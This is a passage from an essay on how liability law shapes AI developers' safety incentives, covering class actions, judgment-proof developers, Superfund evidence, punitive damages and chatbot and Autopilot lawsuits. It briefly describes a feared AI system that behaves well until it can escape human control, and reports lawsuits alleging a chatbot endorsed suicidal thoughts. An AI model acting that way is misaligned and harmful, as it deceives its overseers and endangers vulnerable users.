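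The other four studies concern securities fraud. Two found that foreign companies told shareholders less after a 2010 Supreme Court decision protected some of them from American class actions. Another found that companies at higher risk of such suits disclosed more, and the last found that companies manipulated their earnings less after another company in their industry or region faced a lawsuit. The contrary study found that Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones, although American securities law is stricter. Fitzpatrick gives it less weight because the two countries differ in many other ways.

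None of these studies measured physical safety. The bakers in the bread study faced treble damages, or three times the loss, so it isn't evidence about compensation alone. Telling shareholders more also costs much less than delaying a model for three months.

Critics argue that class actions punish careful and careless companies alike. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Unstable Foundation* (2017), published by a business lobby, points out that almost every case settles once a judge has allowed it to proceed as a class action. The Institute infers that a company that expects to pay however it behaves has no reason to obey the law. It bases this mainly on how rarely such cases reach trial and on judges' remarks about the pressure to settle. If it is right, class actions will do little to improve safety under negligence, where the incentive comes from careful companies paying less.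 The objection is weaker under strict liability, because a careful developer still pays for fewer accidents.

The Institute also complains that victims get very little. In one sample of 562 cases, 87% of the class actions that had ended brought nothing to class members other than the named plaintiffs. After a data breach affecting more than 100 million cardholders, only eleven people filed valid claims under the settlement. Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, regardless of who receives it, so a low claim rate weakens deterrence mainly when the company keeps the unclaimed money.

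### Whether companies see the lawsuits coming

The threat of a lawsuit can influence a company's decision only if the company anticipates the suit. Simard sent a questionnaire to the chief lawyer of every Fortune 500 company and received 49 replies. She asked those whose companies had faced small-claims class actions to rate their ability to foresee such suits when they made the decisions that led to them. For suits based on new legal theories, 75% rated it as low, while for well-established kinds of suit, 75% rated it as high and 12.5% as moderate.

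Fitzpatrick cites Simard's survey as evidence that companies can predict class actions, but Simard is more doubtful. Of 25 companies that had faced a well-established kind of suit, 21 had already been sued in a similar dispute. Companies that followed their competitors' lawsuits closely and used what they learned were no better at avoiding suits. Simard suggests that some companies may not have had time to change, and that others may have changed and been sued anyway. The samples are small, and a survey about lawsuits would not capture misconduct that companies avoided for fear of being sued.

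For now, most AI claims rest on new legal theories, the kind that three-quarters of the lawyers could not foresee. Class actions may therefore have little effect on AI developers until courts have decided more cases.

### Obstacles to class actions over AI

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such terms since 2011. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit over Microsoft's Bing chatbot that was put on hold for arbitration in October 2024. The terms don't bind people who never accepted them, so arbitration clauses protect a developer mainly against its own users and would be little help if its model shut down a power grid.

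A judge must also certify a class action, after considering whether the claims raise common questions and whether the court can manage them together. Claims over a faulty update that cancelled 200,000 bookings in the same way would be fairly good candidates, but claims that a chatbot drove people to self-harm would be poor ones. Each person had different conversations and a different history, so the court would have to examine separately what caused each injury. Fitzpatrick notes that people with physical injuries now have to sue individually.

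Simard adds that judges tend to refuse to certify class actions when the claims are large enough to bring alone. Many victims of a $50 billion accident would have claims of that size, so they would depend less on class actions than people with very small losses. In the DuPont litigation, a class action paid for the research that linked PFOA to disease, and the people who had fallen ill then brought their own claims. The first few trials ended in awards between $1.6 million and $12.5 million, after which DuPont settled the remaining claims together.

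## Harms larger than the developer can pay

DuPont had the money to pay its settlements, but a developer whose model caused $50 billion in damage might lose every case and still pay only part of what it owed. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning the damages exceed its assets and insurance.

When a harm exceeds what the developer can pay, victims aren't fully compensated, and the developer has less incentive to prevent the accident in the first place. A company with assets of A can't lose more than A, so it treats every larger harm as if it were a harm of A. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) analysed this effect on care, and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) added liability insurance to the analysis. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one.

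### A developer with $15 billion

Suppose the developer in the running example has assets of $15 billion and no insurance. Without the safeguards, it has a 1% chance each year of losing all $15 billion, which is an expected cost of $150 million. With them, the chance is 0.4% and the expected cost is $60 million. Under strict liability, the safeguards save it $90 million a year. Under negligence, they save it $150 million, because a careful developer owes nothing. The safeguards cost $200 million, so the developer doesn't buy them under either rule.

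A richer developer would buy them. Under strict liability, the safeguards lower the annual chance of losing A by 0.6 percentage points, so they are worth buying if

0.6% × A > $200 million, or A > $33.3 billion.

Under negligence, they lower that chance from 1% to zero, so the condition is

1% × A > $200 million, or A > $20 billion.

| Developer's assets | Safeguards save under strict liability | Safeguards save under negligence | Does it buy them? |
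|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $90 million | $150 million | No |
| $25 billion | $150 million | $250 million | Only under negligence |
| $40 billion | $240 million | $400 million | Yes |
| $50 billion or more | $300 million | $500 million | Yes |

Shavell finds the same pattern when a company can choose any level of care. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and care rises gradually as assets grow. Under negligence, care jumps to the efficient level once assets reach some point below the size of the harm. In the example, negligence loses this advantage if courts excuse a careless developer for the 40% of accidents that would have happened anyway, because the threshold is then $33.3 billion under both rules.

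Shavell assumes for simplicity that care takes effort but no money. If care costs money, a company facing bankruptcy pays for it partly with funds that would otherwise go to victims, so the company bears only part of the cost. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. The effect is tiny when accidents are rare. In the example, it lowers the threshold under strict liability from $33.3 billion to $33.2 billion.

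Limited assets can also make a harmful product profitable. Suppose, as before, that the model earns $300 million a year. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would not release it. But a developer with $15 billion in assets expects to pay only $150 million a year in damages, so it releases the model without safeguards and expects to make $150 million a year. If the model's value to society is also $300 million a year, society can expect to lose $200 million a year.

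The incentive is weaker still for precautions that reduce the damage from an accident but not its likelihood. Suppose that, for the same $200 million, an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $20 billion. The system would save society $300 million a year, as the safeguards do, but it would save nothing for a strictly liable developer with $15 billion, because the accident would bankrupt that developer either way. Only a developer with more than $40 billion would buy it.

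### Why larger awards don't help

If a court added $50 billion in punitive damages to $50 billion in compensation, a developer with $15 billion in assets would still pay only $15 billion. The United States therefore has the same problem as Germany and Japan when harms exceed a company's assets. Shavell's list of possible remedies includes minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, safety regulation and criminal penalties, but not higher damages.

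Larger awards can still affect a company that has money left to lose. Suppose a strictly liable developer has only a 50% chance of losing in court after an accident, because the victims may be unable to prove that its model caused it. Doubling the damages to $100 billion would make up for this if the developer could pay the full amount. But because it might escape liability, the safeguards save it on average only 0.3% of whatever it can pay, so it needs at least $66.7 billion in assets before they are worth buying. A developer with $40 billion would skip them however much the court awarded.

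### What developers could pay

Insurance may add little to what a developer could pay from its own assets after a very large accident. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total.

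Trout also asked whether the main developers could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but was losing billions a year, and it would probably have needed new money from investors. Trout thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might also be able to raise the money, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere could well go bankrupt.

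OpenAI has since raised far more. *The OpenAI Bubble*, a 2026 article in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the company, describes a $122 billion funding round of which OpenAI had received at least $50 billion. It also reports that OpenAI planned to spend at least $50 billion on computing that year, so much of the cash could be gone by the time a court ordered the company to pay anything.

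Some possible harms are much larger than these sums. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If criminals used a model to increase that by a tenth for one year, the extra damage would be about $50 billion. But it would probably come from thousands of separate attacks, and victims would have trouble tracing most of them to the model. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AI able to carry out cyberattacks may inevitably spread even if developers try to restrict access.

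In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. At the EPA's value of $9.1 million per life, the harm would be $9.1 trillion. Even if courts awarded $2 million per death, damages would be $2 trillion, several times the net assets of any of the four large companies in 2025.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta was heading to a child safety trial with possible damages as large as $1.4 trillion. The final figure may be far lower, but a judgment of that size would exceed even Meta's assets.

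### Why market value overstates what victims would get

A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect it to make. A disaster could eliminate much of that expected profit before the first victim reached court, as customers left and regulators suspended the model. AI companies may be especially exposed. *After the AI Crash* (2026) describes an industry investing trillions of dollars with tens of billions in revenue, and cites J.P. Morgan analysts' estimate that it will need $650 billion a year to justify the investment.

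A developer's remaining assets could be hard to sell. Trout notes that the startups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and their employees' knowledge. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so many of the people who make a developer valuable could leave within weeks.

Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre, usually get paid first. Suppliers could also demand money. Where's Your Ed At attributes $748 billion of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle's contracted future business to OpenAI. OpenAI would not owe all of that if it collapsed, but even a small part could be a large claim on whatever was left.

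A wealthy owner doesn't guarantee that a developer can pay for the harm it causes. Trout cites Elon Musk's fortune, about $374 billion at the time, as a reason to think his AI company xAI could pay. But shareholders generally don't have to cover a company's debts, so Musk could have let xAI go bankrupt and kept the rest of his money. A government might step in, as Japan's did after the Fukushima nuclear accident, but developers that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

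### What the owners have to lose

A fall in market value leaves less for victims, but it also hurts the company's owners. If OpenAI's shareholders stood to lose $300 billion in an accident, the safeguards would save them 0.6% of that, or $1.8 billion, a year on average. Shareholders would want the company to buy the safeguards even if victims were likely to collect very little. When A is used to predict how careful a company will be, it should therefore include everything the owners would lose, whether or not any of it goes to victims.

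Trout similarly criticises the standard model for leaving out future profits and everything else that people running a company care about. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout previously presented inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but now gives at least as much weight to competition, overconfidence and the fact that safety research tends to benefit rivals who didn't pay for it.

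This is a good reason not to apply the $15 billion example to the largest developers. Most of them have far more than $33.3 billion at stake, so the risk of a $50 billion accident should lead them to buy a $200 million precaution. But Trout's test only goes up to $20 billion, and even these developers have too little incentive when harms are much larger or precautions more expensive.

Suppose the accident would kill a million people, with the same probabilities as before. Lowering its annual chance from 1% to 0.4% is worth about $55 billion a year to society, but at most $1.8 billion to a strictly liable developer whose owners have $300 billion to lose. The owners would still pay for the $200 million safeguards. But they would refuse to spend $5 billion a year on a precaution with the same effect, such as holding back every new model for several months, even though society would gain eleven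 times the cost. Under negligence, being careful would be worth $3 billion a year to them, which is still less than the precaution costs.

Competition can push a developer to take risks in order to survive. If holding back its models raised the chance of going out of business by one percentage point a year but lowered the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.6 points, its owners would lose more than they gained. This holds whatever the company is worth, because they would lose all of it in either case. A startup that needs new funding every year may well see its choice this way.

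### Evidence from industrial pollution

Companies seem to take less care when the law protects them from the full cost of the harm. Some of the best evidence comes from Superfund, the American law that lets the EPA make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. If a subsidiary can't pay, the EPA may try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, appeals courts in some parts of the country made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or in some places if they merely had the power to. Other courts did so only in exceptional cases, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, and after that parents generally had to pay only if they had run the polluting plant themselves or had abused the corporate form.

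*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used the ruling as a natural experiment. About half of the plants in the data were in areas where the ruling gave parent companies new protection, and the rest were in areas where parents were already protected. The study tracked pollution from 1994 to 2003 at plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies, and compared plants with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

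Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company had no reason to react to the ruling, and their pollution didn't rise.

The affected plants became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce pollution. Production and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution didn't come from making more goods. Around the time the Supreme Court heard arguments in the case, share prices also rose by about 1% at companies with many plants in the affected areas, which suggests that investors valued the protection.

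The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores. This fits the theory, because a parent needs protection only if its subsidiary can't pay. The effect was about three times as large for parents closer to financial distress as for healthier ones. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons, because the affected and unaffected subsidiaries within each group differed in other ways.

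Some polluters turned out to be judgment-proof. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

### Moving the risk to a smaller company

A company can also limit what it stands to lose by leaving dangerous work to someone with fewer assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, which gives companies plenty of time to separate the dangerous work from their main assets. Ringleb and Wiggins linked substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered hazardous industries to changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s.

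Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern. When companies faced lawsuits over employees' exposure to hazardous materials, they were more likely to leave stages of production to other firms, and small firms' share of the work grew. These two studies are weaker evidence about safety than Akey and Appel's, because small firms can enter an industry for many reasons and a count of new firms doesn't measure injuries to workers.

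### Whether large AI developers would respond in the same way

Alphabet and Microsoft are far from bankruptcy, unlike the distressed parents that drove much of the increase in pollution. They would pay the full amount if they lost a lawsuit for a few billion dollars. But the increase was larger for publicly traded parents than for the whole sample, so a company's size is apparently no safeguard once the law lets it confine a risk to a subsidiary.

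A large AI company could try to do this by training its riskiest models in a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary would need billions of dollars' worth of computing to train a leading model, but it could rent the computers from its parent and own very little. Courts might still hold the parent liable if the parent's own staff made the safety decisions. It might be easier to let small deployers sell the most dangerous uses. If a ten-person startup put a model in charge of a chemical plant and the plant exploded, the victims might find it much easier to prove that the startup was careless than that the developer was.

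The 5% to 9% increase in pollution is harmful but modest, and most of the plants' behaviour evidently depended on other things. Operating plants had to follow separate federal rules on handling toxic waste, regardless of their parent companies' liability. AI developers have fewer detailed safety rules, so weaker liability could affect them more. But they are more prominent than most chemical plants, and a scandal might hurt them more. We can't tell from the pollution studies which of these differences matters more.

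### Harms that would leave no court

The developer with $15 billion would lose all of it after a $50 billion accident, but it would pay nothing after a disaster that destroyed the legal system. Weil observes that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that much smaller catastrophes might also stop the courts from working. The prospect of damages gives the developer no reason to prevent such a disaster, regardless of the liability rule or the company's wealth.

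The company's executives would still have reason to prevent a catastrophe that would probably kill them too. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But someone who considers only their own survival ignores the roughly eight billion other lives at stake, and may accept a risk that almost everyone else would refuse. Executives may also believe that a less careful competitor will build the same system anyway.

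Liability for smaller accidents could indirectly reduce the risk of larger ones. If the same weakness in a model could cause either a $5 billion accident or the end of civilisation, a developer that fixes it to avoid the first also makes the second less likely. Trout makes this argument for catastrophes that insurers could cover. The argument works less well for the kind of AI system that worries Weil most, which would behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system might cause no smaller accidents for the developer to pay for or learn from.

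Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments couldn't make up the difference either if the harm threatened humanity's existence, because they would be as judgment-proof as the developer. Weil and Trout both want developers to pay before such a disaster. Weil would do this through larger damages awards after near misses, and Trout through compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk.

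## Punitive damages in theory and in American courts

A larger award can't make a developer pay more than it has, but if the developer can afford it, a larger award can make up for other harms it never pays for. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, worked out how much larger the award would have to be. The idea is much older. Calandrillo, in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's advice to increase a punishment to counterbalance the chance of escaping it.

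### The multiplier

Suppose an accident causes harm H, and the probability that the developer has to pay for it is q. If the court awards damages of D whenever the developer loses, the developer expects to pay qD for each accident. Under strict liability, the incentive is right when that equals the harm:

qD = H, so D = H/q.

The damages multiplier is therefore 1/q. Compensation already accounts for H, so the punitive part is

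H/q − H = H(1 − q)/q.

In the running example, if q is 50%, damages for the $50 billion accident should be $100 billion, half of it punitive. The safeguards then save a strictly liable developer 0.6% × 50% × $100 billion, or $300 million a year. This equals the amount they save society, and the developer buys the safeguards.

If the developer paid for only 30% of the harm, punitive damages would have to be about 2.3 times compensation. If it always paid for the harm, punitive damages would be zero, however badly it had behaved.

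The formula depends on q, which courts can rarely observe. If a court thinks q is 25% when it is 50%, it will award four times the harm, and the developer will expect to pay twice the harm. The developer would then spend up to $600 million a year on a precaution that prevents only $300 million in harm. The value of q also varies with the kind of harm. Parents who find their son's conversations with a chatbot on his phone have a much better chance of proving a case than someone whose savings went to an anonymous scammer using the same model.

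### What American courts ask instead

American courts decide whether to award punitive damages mostly by how badly the defendant behaved. In California, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, a senior manager must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. Florida requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In product cases, its courts have required a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal in the Autopilot case.

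Suppose an AI agent has a bug that occasionally corrupts small firms' accounts, and nine firms in ten never discover the cause. The formula gives punitive damages of nine times compensation, but a court would award none if the developer had been merely careless. Now suppose executives ignore written warnings, and their model causes a blackout that everyone traces to the model within a day. A jury could award punitive damages, although the formula gives zero.

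Calandrillo thinks the courts are wrong. He would award punitive damages only where the defendant could have escaped liability, whether or not its conduct was outrageous. Under both approaches, companies that hide evidence could face punitive damages, because concealment is blameworthy and helps them escape liability.

### The Supreme Court's limits

In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor sued BMW because it had repainted his new car before the sale without telling him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, or $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold nationwide. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court held that even $2 million, 500 times the loss, was unconstitutional. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and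 what civil penalties apply to similar conduct.

The jury had roughly applied Polinsky and Shavell's formula, under which total damages should be 1,000 times the loss if one buyer in 1,000 finds out and sues. The Supreme Court accepted that a high ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, but it objected to Alabama punishing BMW for sales in other states, where the company's policy may have been legal.

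*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused to settle claims against a Utah driver, exposing him to a judgment far above his coverage. He and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's highest court defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The US Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the couple. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that the limit may be 1:1 where compensation is substantial. The justices' wariness of the Utah court's argument is understandable, since odds of one in 50,000, taken literally, would have justified awarding one couple $50 billion.

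Before *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) reached the Supreme Court, an Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had asked the jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court ruled that jurors may consider harm to other people when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not use the award to punish the defendant for that harm. This is a problem for the multiplier, whose purpose is to charge a company for harm to people who never collect. The widow still kept her punitive award, about 97 times her compensation, because Oregon's highest court upheld it again on other grounds.

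*Exxon v. Baker* (2008) arose from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. A jury had awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court had halved it. The Supreme Court reduced the award to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The ruling interpreted maritime law and did not bind state courts. Justice Ginsburg wondered whether the Court would eventually make 1:1 the limit everywhere, but it has not done so.

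Calandrillo, who contributed to a brief supporting the award, argues that compensation for the oil spill left out much of the harm. Maritime law largely excluded losses to tourism and some of the fishermen's losses, the claimants could not recover for emotional or cultural harm, and some of the damage was still unknown at trial. Punitive damages could account for those losses, even though the formula would seem to leave no room for them because everyone knew who had spilled the oil. They might do the same after an AI accident whose victims suffered mainly financial harm.

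If punitive damages are capped at r times compensation, they can fully offset the chance that a developer escapes liability only when the probability q that it is held liable is at least 1/(1 + r).

| Maximum ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Where it applies | Smallest q it can fully offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Maritime cases, after *Exxon v. Baker* | 50% |
| 3:1 | Florida, in most cases | 25% |
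| 9:1 | Most other cases, after *State Farm v. Campbell* | 10% |

If DuPont had a 6.25% chance of having to pay for its pollution, the formula would set punitive damages at 15 times compensation, which is more than a court could normally award.

### Caps, shared awards and insurance

States add their own rules. Virginia limits punitive damages to $350,000, an amount that would make no difference to a large developer. Texas generally limits them to twice the economic loss plus up to $750,000, and Nebraska doesn't allow them. California, where most of the chatbot suits are, has no general cap.

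Some states keep part of any punitive damages award. Georgia takes 75% in product liability cases, after legal costs, and Oregon takes 70% in most cases. The company pays the same amount whether or not the state takes a share, but claimants have less reason to pursue an award that goes mostly to the state. Both sides can also gain by settling before a verdict and describing the whole payment as compensation.

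California and New York don't let companies insure against punitive damages, while many other states do. A ban makes the company pay the damages itself, which helps deterrence if insurers would not have charged reckless clients higher premiums. It also leaves claimants with less to collect if the company has few assets.

### How often juries award them

Punitive damages are uncommon. *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek 2011), a report for the US Justice Department, found that claimants sought them in 12% of about 25,000 civil trials and won them in 700, or 5% of the trials claimants won. The median award was $64,000, and about three-quarters of the awards were no more than three times compensation. In *Exxon v. Baker*, the Supreme Court cited research that put the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in jury trials at 0.62:1. The mean was 2.9:1 because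 a few awards were very large relative to compensation.

The largest punitive awards can be many thousands of times the compensation. *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Del Rossi and Viscusi 2009) identified 100 awards of at least $100 million between 1985 and 2008. These awards averaged $3 billion, though 73% were below $500 million in 2008 dollars. A quarter were against energy or chemical companies. After *State Farm*, blockbuster awards became fewer and smaller, and their ratios to compensation fell. A general rule limiting punitive damages to the amount of compensation would have eliminated most blockbuster awards.

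Courts later reduced or overturned many of these awards. The five against cigarette makers averaged $44.5 billion, and none survived intact. Florida's highest court threw out the largest, for $145 billion, and the Illinois Supreme Court overturned one for $3.1 billion. A single California smoker's award fell from $28 billion to $13.8 million after a second trial. Another award fell from $3 billion to $50 million, and one in Oregon fell from $150 million to $25 million after a retrial. These were extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how more ordinary awards fare on appeal. Even so, a developer deciding how much to spend on safety should heavily discount the initial amounts.

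### Whether companies can predict them

Researchers disagree about how erratic punitive damages are. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg et al., 1997) examined a year of jury trials in 45 large counties. Punitive awards rose strongly with compensatory awards, and juries seemed especially reluctant to award punitive damages in product liability and medical malpractice cases. The relationship between punitive and compensatory awards also held in 25 years of awards from California and Cook County, Illinois.

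Polinsky replied that counting verdicts understates the importance of punitive damages, because the threat of them also affects the much larger number of cases that settle. He added that a strong average relationship can still leave a wide range of possible awards for any one company. And even perfectly predictable awards might be the wrong size, because deterrence depends on the probability of escaping liability, which the study didn't measure.

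*Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* (Hersch and Viscusi, 2004) focused on punitive awards of at least $100 million. Juries made 95% of these awards, and the awards were not significantly correlated with compensatory damages. Eisenberg and Wells then reanalysed the data on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very large awards, and found a strong relationship.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of cases. A routine case will probably end in a modest award or none, while a case that outrages a jury could produce an award of almost any size. A company that cares only about expected cost can still respond sensibly to erratic awards, as long as less careful companies pay more on average. Unpredictability is a bigger problem if awards depend mainly on which jury hears the case.

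### The Autopilot verdict

Tesla had won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*). In *Benavides*, the 2025 case over the Florida crash, the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver. The claimants argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also called Tesla's warnings inadequate and the name "Autopilot" misleading.

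Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers offered to settle for $60 million before the verdict. Tesla refused, and the jury awarded about four times as much. The offer was also higher than Tesla's eventual $42.6 million share of the compensation, which suggests that the prospect of punitive damages can raise settlement amounts even in cases that never reach a jury.

The appeal is now before the federal Eleventh Circuit, which had not reported a decision by early December 2026. Part of the dispute is over how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the cap should be based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million. The trial judge used the victims' full losses of about $129 million, so the $200 million award was well within the cap. The Chamber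 objects that, under the judge's approach, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and could face $3 million in punitive damages.

The judge's base makes more sense if the aim is to charge Tesla for the total harm, while the Chamber's makes more sense if the aim is to punish Tesla for its share of the blame. In total, Tesla would pay 5.7 times its own share of the victims' losses, or 1.9 times all of their losses. Under the formula, the award would be right if Tesla usually paid for about 18% of the harm it was responsible for, but nobody gave the jury an estimate of that percentage.

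Tesla might escape liability in other cases. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Claimants without such an expert might have lost.

A Florida appeals court earlier rejected punitive damages against Tesla in *Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the car met industry standards and the company had warned drivers about misuse. The Chamber says this precedent should decide *Benavides* too. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award.

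### Suits over chatbots

No chatbot case appears to have reached a verdict yet. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for coordination, which described eight of the suits. Five of those eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

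*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026) describes four new private suits filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on a single day in October, along with a proposed class action over children's data. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants. State attorneys general have also sued the company.

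OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a murder-suicide because of similar proceedings in state court. The judge refused in April, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. The claims include strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and "survival", meaning a claim that the dead person could have brought. In California, relatives can't recover punitive damages for wrongful death itself, but the estate may be able to recover them through a survival claim.

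In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI is right, it would owe no compensation, let alone punitive damages.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement without disclosing the terms. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

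A secret settlement costs the company money but gives its competitors little idea of what similar conduct would cost them. It also leaves open whether a jury would treat a chatbot's failings as malice or ordinary carelessness by its developer. In California, claimants seeking punitive damages will have to show what senior managers knew before a release, so internal warnings and test results could matter more than the chatbot's conversations.

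### Whether juries punish companies for weighing risks

Punitive damages may discourage companies from thinking carefully about risk. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a car's fuel tank caught fire and badly burned six people. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which a company engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 per life and divided by 41 million cars to get $2.40 a car. The plaintiffs said a safer tank would have cost $8.59. A judge later cut the punitive award to $1.09 billion.

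The memo comes close to applying the Hand formula, and a company that never did the calculation would have left no such evidence. Viscusi studied this problem in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), using several hundred mock jurors. They tended to punish a carmaker more if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it. Using a higher value of life in the analysis didn't help the company and could increase the award, perhaps because jurors then started from a larger number.

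An AI developer could face the same difficulty. Suppose it rejects a precaution that costs $400 million a year and would prevent $300 million in expected harm, which is reasonable under the Hand formula. If the accident then happens and 2,750 people die, a memo explaining the decision could look like proof that the company had put a price on their lives. The developer may therefore buy the precaution anyway, or avoid putting its reasoning in writing.

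In experiments cited by Del Rossi and Viscusi, jurors who knew that an accident had happened judged the earlier conduct more harshly than it deserved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that verdicts like the one against Tesla discourage safety improvements, since the company might have avoided liability by selling a car without driver assistance. It adds that the largest federal penalty for a related series of vehicle safety violations is $105 million, about half the punitive award against Tesla.

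One reply is that General Motors got the calculation wrong. At the EPA's 2009 value of $9.1 million per life, the deaths in the memo come to about $111 a car, far more than the safer tank would have cost, even adjusted for inflation. The jurors may have objected to the low value the company put on life, though Viscusi's experiment suggests that a higher value wouldn't have satisfied them. Part of the claim against Tesla was about how it had promoted Autopilot. Tesla could have chosen a less confident name without removing any safety feature.

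The legal threshold also protects careful companies. If courts award punitive damages only for recklessness and can recognise it, even a huge award gives a careful developer no reason to overspend. The overdeterrence argument therefore depends on how often juries mistake reasonable decisions for reckless ones, and how often judges correct those mistakes. The experiments show that such mistakes are possible, but mock jurors don't deliberate for days or hear a company's experts. Because Exxon had funded some of this research, the Supreme Court declined to rely on it in *Exxon v. Baker*.

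Asking juries to apply the multiplier might not solve the problem. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000), Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman told participants how likely a company's wrongdoing was to be discovered. They did not award more when discovery was less likely. They seemed to be deciding how much punishment the company deserved, which is also roughly what jurors are legally supposed to do.

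### How far the United States departs from compensation only

In ordinary cases, punitive damages add little to the incentive to invest in safety. Suppose again that a strictly liable developer pays for half the harm, so it expects to pay $250 million a year in compensation without the safeguards and $100 million with them. If a developer without the safeguards also pays punitive damages in 5% of the cases it loses, at the mean ratio of 2.9:1, its expected payments rise to about $286 million. If a developer with the safeguards never pays punitive damages, the safeguards now save $186 million a year instead of $150 million, but they still cost more than they save.

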